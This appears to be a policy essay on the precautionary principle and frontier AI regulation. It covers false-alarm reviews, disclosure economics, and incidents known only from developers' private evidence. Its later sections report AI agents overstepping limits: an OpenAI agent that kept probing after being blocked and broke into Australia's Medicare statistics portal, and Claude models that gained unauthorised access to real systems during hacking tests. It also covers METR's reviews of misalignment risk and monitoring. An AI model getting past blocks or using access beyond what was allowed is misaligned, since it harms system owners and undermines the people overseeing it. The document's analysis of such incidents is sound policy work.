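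Given these theorems, defenders of the principle who hold that no benefit can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe must accept that society should give up enormous benefits for any meaningful reduction in that chance. If they allow some benefits to make up for it, precaution starts to look like cost-benefit analysis with a heavy weight on bad outcomes. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved further results that illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any such trade-offs. The Commission's version allows them, so the theorems mostly don't apply to it. Its main addition to cost-benefit analysis is a duty to keep researching and to review the decision.

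According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would keep the precautionary principle as advice on what to believe rather than what to do. For example, an official would consider all the experts' views, including minority views.

### Gardiner's and Steel's limits on precaution

Other philosophers have tried to defend the principle by limiting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes, but only under certain conditions. He took three from the philosopher John Rawls: people must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

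CFCs in spray cans came close to meeting all four conditions. In 1974 chemists predicted that these gases would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most of their uses in spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Nobody could give a reliable probability of that damage in 1978, but the danger was realistic and severe, and manufacturers could use other propellants. The flaw-finding model does not meet the conditions, because its defensive uses are very important and withholding it does not guarantee hospitals a tolerable outcome.

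Daniel Steel allows precaution in more cases. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), he requires that it be proportionate, which he defines as consistent and efficient. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid the measure it recommends, and efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent measures. One version that Boyer-Kassem quotes from Steel would restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it could lead to a catastrophe. If such a mechanism is enough to rule out selling the flaw-finding model, it may also be enough to rule out leaving flaws in a power grid unrepaired. The regulator would then have to demand stronger evidence of both dangers, or find a measure that the principle does not also forbid, such as giving the model to defenders first.

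*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes how regulators made bacon safer without banning nitrites. Producers add nitrites to cured meat to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A ban would have reduced the risk of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction that forms the cancer-causing chemicals. Within a year of the start of monitoring, those chemicals had disappeared from nearly all bacon, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

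Steel's requirements resolve Sunstein's objection when a remedy like this exists. But under these requirements, the principle can't determine which option to choose when every option could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, so the regulator has to go back to estimating probabilities and losses.

### Permissionless innovation

The American policy writer Adam Thierer rejects the precautionary principle in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that a government should step in only if somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. In his view, nobody can foresee a technology's best uses, so policies designed around the worst cases prevent those uses from appearing. He also thinks that people adapt to new technologies and learn from failures, and that courts can deal with most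 harms under existing laws on fraud, negligence and defective products. His main example is the internet, which the US government left largely to private companies in the 1990s.

The presumption that a technology should be allowed until harm is demonstrated works well if harm appears quickly, starts small and has a culprit who can pay. Asbestos is a hard case because the diseases it causes take decades to develop. Millions of people had breathed the dust by the time victims sued in large numbers, and the biggest American producer, Johns-Manville, sought bankruptcy protection in 1982. Nuclear weapons are another hard case. Winter and Bullock remark in *Radical Optionality* that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy them and deal with misuse afterwards.

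Thierer accepts some precaution against threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. That exception covers nuclear weapons but not asbestos, whose harm was far from immediate. It also brings him closer to moderate defenders of precaution, who would not restrict harmless inventions either. They still disagree about how to treat an invention before anyone knows whether it is harmless.

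Winter and Bullock lean towards Thierer's side of that question because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is a fair reason not to fear a technology merely because it is new. It is a weaker reason when somebody has specific evidence of danger, since the record includes many technologies that nobody had reason to fear.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

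The record of past warnings might show which presumption is wrong more often. The European Environment Agency collected much of that record in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. In every case study in the first volume, governments had early warnings of harm and failed to act on them. For instance, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

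The collection contains no false warnings, so it can show how governments ignore warnings but not how often warnings prove right. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Through literature searches and interviews, they compiled 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, and finally journal articles.

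| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found that only 4 were genuine. They concluded that false alarms are rare and that governments worry about them too much. The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it does not support the larger conclusion because it does not measure how often precautionary rules turn out to be unnecessary. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, and nobody knows how many other precautionary rules exist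 or how many were needless.

The result also depends on how the 2007 review treats uncertainty. If scientists are only 60% confident that a substance is harmless, a rule against it does not count as a false alarm. If all 32 unsettled risks proved imaginary, and regulators had acted on each of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the review also called some highly uncertain risks "real" on inadequate grounds, such as a statistical association that might not be causal, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main findings.

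Another problem is that the definition depends only on whether a risk existed. As the threshold formula shows, a rule against a real but tiny risk can cost far more than it saves, yet it would not qualify as a false alarm in the review.

### What the four false alarms cost

Two of the four false alarms have little to do with restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture wrongly expected a plant disease to destroy much of the corn harvest again, and had more corn planted. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, but no epidemic followed.

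About 40 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and they suspended the programme. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government paid $83 million in compensation, on top of the cost of the programme.

Although the alarm was false, the decision was defensible on the evidence available at the time. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccination. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, the spending would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was at least about 7%, before counting lives saved or side effects.

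The officials' worse mistake was to neglect one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine but store it until the flu began to spread. Some officials privately rejected this as too slow, since the 1957 pandemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone, but the advisory committee never properly discussed it. Storing the vaccine would have avoided the side effects, though vaccination might have started late if the epidemic had come.

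The cases of saccharin and food irradiation more closely resemble the choice facing a regulator of AI. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats did not seem to operate in humans. People could still buy saccharin, so the mistake probably did little harm.

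Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. In 1968 the US government withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review found in 1981 that irradiated food was safe at the usual doses, and the US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits of irradiation would exceed its costs by more than two to one. But many consumers did not want irradiated food, and food companies could also reduce contamination by keeping their factories cleaner. Hansen and Tickner conclude that such alternatives limit the harm from a false alarm. Regulators therefore have reason to ask whether people denied a technology have a good substitute.

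They also argue that all four false alarms stimulated research or innovation. Swine flu, for example, led to a national system for tracking disease. But they do not estimate what people would have discovered or invented without the false alarms, so this benefit is uncertain.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Critics of precaution usually rely on larger examples, above all nuclear power. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear plants too expensive to replace fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that American utilities lost interest in nuclear power mainly for economic reasons. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine, as borrowing became expensive and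 demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Safety rules may have added to the cost of building, so it is hard to say how many of the deaths precaution caused.

Germany is a cleaner test because it closed working reactors, shutting down about half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The closures probably did more harm than good, but they would not count as a false alarm in Hansen and Tickner's review, because the danger of a nuclear accident was real.

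Hansen and Tickner class genetically modified crops as unsettled, but the evidence on food safety has become firmer since then. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Effects on ecosystems are harder to rule out because they vary with the crop and the place. The 2018 commentary *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified* defends precaution on this ground, arguing that natural processes interact with technology in poorly understood ways and that the damage may be irreversible.

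The best-known estimate of the harm done by this caution concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A to people who lack it. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million life years in India. However, Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that regulation caused only part of the delay, because breeders also struggled to produce varieties that yielded well.

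### Asilomar and the relaxation of early limits

Genetic engineering also had early limits that did not last. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people, though nobody had seen this happen. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

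Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments had to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded.

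Researchers then tested the fear in a maximum-security laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less able to cause an infection than the virus was. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions.

The limits on recombinant DNA research delayed some researchers but did not stop the technology. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England to find the required level of containment, and the experiment failed. Scientists working with the company Genentech instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules did not cover, and produced human insulin in bacteria the same year.

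Most of the original fear proved unfounded, so the 1976 rules can reasonably be called a false alarm, yet they are not among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. Their absence is another sign that the list is incomplete. It also suggests that lists of complaints leave out needless rules that a government soon relaxes, because fewer people keep complaining about them.

The rules were easy to relax because the researchers who had to follow them wanted to show that the rules were unnecessary, and could do so safely with mice in a sealed room. A sealed test could not show how criminals would use the flaw-finding model. The organisers of Asilomar also kept deliberate misuse, including biological weapons, off the agenda, so the later relaxation gives little evidence of how safely a government could lift limits on a technology that people want to use as a weapon.

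## Evidence that only developers hold

The biologists who tested recombinant DNA on mice published their results, so anyone could see why the rules were relaxed. A regulator deciding about the flaw-finding model depends on test results from a company that may lose sales if they look bad and can withhold most of them. Much of the best evidence about the risks of frontier AI is private evidence, meaning that outsiders cannot see or check it.

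Some of the evidence that only developers hold comes from models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic had models of Mythos Preview's class in February 2026, about two months before it announced one, according to a statement by Amodei that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A developer also has unpublished test results and logs of what people asked its models to do and what the models did. Its incident records may include break-ins that the victims never noticed.

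### Why silence should give a company away

In theory, private evidence should not stay private for long. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both made this argument in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, and who may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers will assume the worst if the seller stays silent, so any seller whose product is better than the worst will disclose its quality.

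Suppose that AI models have a risk level of 1, 5 or 9, each equally likely, and that every company has tested its model. If a company doesn't publish its results, the regulator assumes that its model has the average risk of all the models with unpublished results. If no company publishes, the regulator treats each model as a 5. A company whose model is a 1 does better by publishing. The remaining models then average 7, so a company whose model is a 5 publishes too. Only the 9s are left, and the regulator correctly treats each unpublished model as a 9, even though no law requires disclosure.

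This works only if the regulator knows that the company has results to hide. Suppose that three out of six companies have not tested their models and cannot prove that they haven't. Their models have an average risk of 5, and the other three companies have found risks of 1, 5 and 9. If only the company with the 9 hides its result, the average risk among it and the three untested companies is (5 + 5 + 5 + 9) / 4 = 6. The company with the 5 still publishes, because 5 is better than 6, but the company with the 9 gains by hiding. If the regulator blocks only models above 7, the most dangerous one stays on sale.

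Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analysed this kind of failure in 1985. The failure becomes less serious as testing becomes more common. If only one company in ten were untested, the silent companies would have an average risk of 8, and the regulator in the example would block them.

A company may also have a good reason to withhold test results. They can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, as with the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview found. A regulator who always treated withholding as an admission of danger would punish companies for being careful.

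People may also be too trusting to infer bad news from silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it, and another had to guess it. Players with bad numbers often kept quiet, and their partners then guessed too favourably.

### Why a company may prefer not to test

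So far the example has treated the set of companies that have tested their models as fixed. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Steven Shavell modeled sellers who choose whether to learn about their products. He and Mitchell Polinsky applied the idea to dangerous products in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) and found that forcing companies to disclose what they know can discourage them from learning it.

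The same numbers show why. This table gives the risk that the regulator attributes to each company when half of them are untested:

| Company | Disclosure is voluntary | Disclosure is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, risk of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tested, risk of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tested, risk of 9 | 6 (keeps quiet) | 9 |
| Average for tested companies | 4 | 5 |
| Untested | 6 | 5 |

Under voluntary disclosure, a company that tests its model can expect the public to give it a risk score of 4, compared with 6 for a company that doesn't test, because it can publish good results and hide bad ones. Under compulsory disclosure it loses this advantage, and would be paying for a test that, on average, doesn't change its reputation. If the regulator also blocks models that score above 7, a company that tests has a one-in-three chance of losing its product, while an untested company can keep selling.

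The regulator therefore has to weigh better disclosure of existing test results against the possibility that companies will test less in future. Companies do have other reasons to test, since they can't fix faults they haven't found and customers may insist on testing. Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference if a company must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. The company then gains nothing by making the product look safer than it is. This finding is little help with the largest AI risks, because a company cannot pay in full for damage that exceeds its assets.

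In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper on this research in 1983 and closed his laboratory the next year. He told Congress in 1994 that the company had worried about producing evidence that could hurt it in lawsuits. Evidence is also lost when a company's lawyers advise employees not to write down dangers.

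### Tobacco and Exxon

The tobacco companies' private evidence mattered more for some questions than for others. Outsiders established the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but one executive wrote that "doubt is our product", and the companies paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. They also supported research organisations that called for more studies.

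Tobacco companies knew about nicotine addiction long before the public did. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General did not reach that conclusion until 1988. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The memo leaked that same year.

Regulation was weak in the meantime. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies lobbied against anything stronger, including a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. If the companies had faced the prospect of such a bill much earlier, it could have encouraged them to be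 open.

Exxon's forecasts are easier to check because the years they covered have passed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

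The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. Exxon's projections averaged 72%. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. In public, the company described climate projections as uncertain or speculative.

The industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, did much the same. According to the California report, an engineer warned the institute's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger and recommended more fossil fuel.

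Governments already had access to climate forecasts similar to those in Exxon's files, because the company's projections agreed with those of independent scientists and its own researchers published some of their work in journals. Seeing the files might therefore not have led governments to act. But they lacked Exxon's admission that it found those forecasts credible, which would have been valuable because the company was encouraging people to doubt them.

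Casper and colleagues see the same pattern of denial and delay in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer, and worry that AI companies will repeat it. They print three anonymous calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess which came from people discussing AI and which from defenders of tobacco or fossil fuels, which is hard to do. This shows how easily a company can borrow the language of science, but also that the language alone is not a sign of bad faith. The California report avoids attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have published safety policies and supported transparency.

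Private evidence matters more for AI than for smoking or climate change. Outsiders could follow a group of smokers or measure the temperature without a company's permission, but they need a developer's agreement to study its unreleased models or read its logs.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

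The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the portal blocked it, as Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

Documents released to the Australian parliament show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

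| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the flaw |
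| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, the company apparently had not recognised what had happened. It spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", according to the explanation reported in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of those 29 days. To shorten the earlier delay, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely while they were running. The government was responsible for the nine days after the email and for failing to notice the intrusion in June.

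Waiting for demonstrated harm can mean waiting for a developer to report an event that has already happened, though it is usually thought to mean waiting for the event itself. In this case, the event had occurred on the government's own computers, and the government was waiting for the developer to search its logs and send an email.

Albanese had good reason to be angry about the delay. But OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its old runs, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. If governments respond to such reports mainly with outrage and threats of prosecution, they give companies the incentive not to look that Polinsky and Shavell described. Punishing late reports more heavily than prompt ones would do less damage, but a company that didn't look would still go unpunished.

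Developers can also have trouble finding the evidence they hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) had found three of the cases by July. The fourth happened in January, but the company discovered it only in August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator.

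Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. A company can therefore hold evidence it does not know about, and here an outsider's request for data helped bring it to light. The final search relied on an Anthropic model to judge the conduct of Anthropic models, which is a little awkward, although people could hardly have read 9.2 million transcripts.

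The developer also gets to interpret the evidence first. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Anthropic later retreated from its position, according to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

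### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

One way to learn how much private evidence matters is to compare what a developer publishes with what an outsider concludes after seeing unpublished evidence. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has made this comparison several times with Anthropic. It takes no payment for the work, but developers give it free use of their models.

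In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* and gave METR a fuller one. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

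Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change the overall rating, since they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it does affect how long the rating is likely to hold, because good monitoring may keep the risk low as models improve, while the next models might be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who read only the redacted version could have agreed with METR's rating of the risk in July but underestimated the risk over the following year.

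Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal report, so they could not find anything the company had left out or failed to notice. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

A second review, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help to build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone expects. According to the public report, the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

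The two statements are consistent, and the private one included the caveat that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a number well under 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger.

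For the November work, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a serious reason, and the decision may have been right, but the public now has to trust METR about those findings instead of Anthropic.

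Outside review is useful even when a developer's report includes the evidence. In May, METR (2026) had examined the same part of Anthropic's February report, which relied on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

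Anthropic has also disclosed things that no outsider could have discovered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. The company with a risk of 5 in the earlier example does the same, publishing a mediocre result so that nobody assumes its risk is 9. Readers can reasonably trust such a company more than a silent one, but they cannot tell from its disclosures whether it left out something worse.

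### Alarming claims that outsiders cannot check

Private evidence also makes a developer's warnings of danger hard to check. If the maker of the flaw-finding model says it is too dangerous to sell without restrictions, the regulator may be no better able to check this than a claim that the model is harmless.

Critics see commercial motives in such warnings. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that the binding rules Amodei proposed in June would protect Anthropic from competition. Like Lyons, he worries about small companies. He says that they could not afford the compulsory tests, and that limits on open models would push those models' users towards companies like Anthropic. He calls this regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to suit itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another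 suspicion, that industry leaders want a slowdown because they are spending enormous sums on a race that none of them can win.

A company can want a rule that hurts its rivals and still be right about the danger, so these motives are a better reason to doubt its proposed remedy than to doubt its facts. Miller's point about cost is weaker for frontier models than for small ones, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably pay for testing. His point about open models is stronger. A developer that gives its model away has less income to pay for tests, and customers would lose a cheap alternative if the government blocked the model. A regulator should examine closely who gains from a rule that a developer recommends, even if it accepts the developer's account of the risk.

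In his reply to Calvin, Amodei argues that Anthropic's warnings have cost it money. He says that holding back models of Mythos Preview's class from February to June probably sacrificed much of a several-month lead, and that the company's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own laxer ones. Calvin had pointed to conduct that seems to conflict with the warnings, such as heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research. Amodei responds that a company at the frontier has far more influence on safety. That may be true, but a company that cared only about profit could say the same, so the response does not help an outsider judge whether the warnings are sincere.

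The sacrifices are better evidence, because a company would have less reason to make sacrifices if it did not believe its own warnings. But they show at most that the company is sincere, and it may still be wrong. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that the model turned out to be harmless, though he thinks the caution was reasonable at the time.

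Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word about Mythos Preview because the company had shown a number of real flaws and persuaded some of the world's largest technology companies to cooperate, and because he thought a false claim would have backfired quickly. This suggests that regulators could ask how soon outsiders would find out if a developer's warning were false. Software makers could confirm a reported flaw within days, but a warning about what an unreleased model might do in two years could go unchecked until then.

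Dismissing developers' warnings as marketing also has risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said AI was speeding up their research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that many outsiders discounted this and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% in 2026. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had an obvious reason to exaggerate its progress because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, but METR found that the company's public report had understated that progress.

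## How regulators obtain developers' evidence

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from an email OpenAI sent, and METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's report because Anthropic let it read both. A government that does not want to depend on a company's goodwill can require it to publish documents, report incidents and admit auditors. It can also subpoena particular files or protect employees who come forward.

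Three American states and the European Union now have such rules for frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law draws on key elements of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

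The EU obtains developers' evidence through the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the binding AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, and the New York State Senate (2026) printed the amended RAISE Act. The Illinois law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the EU chapter, and the European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines. Their main terms are:

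| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Arithmetic operations used in training | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue at which the main duties begin | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
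| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside review | Company describes its own practice | Company describes its own practice | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Protection listed as a sign of good practice |
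| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual sales up to $1.5 billion, while New York or Illinois could fine it at most $3 million for a repeat violation. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents under the state laws, but the main penalty clauses apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company like DeepSeek, which trained a leading model cheaply, might therefore have to report an incident but face no fine for failing to do so.

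The EU's lower computing threshold instead risks covering too many models. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add a capability test, so that officials would not spend time on models well behind the frontier.

### Published frameworks and model reports

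Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

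Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This is valuable because a company may use a powerful model for months before announcing it, as Anthropic did with models of Mythos Preview's class. But the requirement yields no information about risk in a quarter when the company makes no assessment.

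None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that says the company does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for a material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification.

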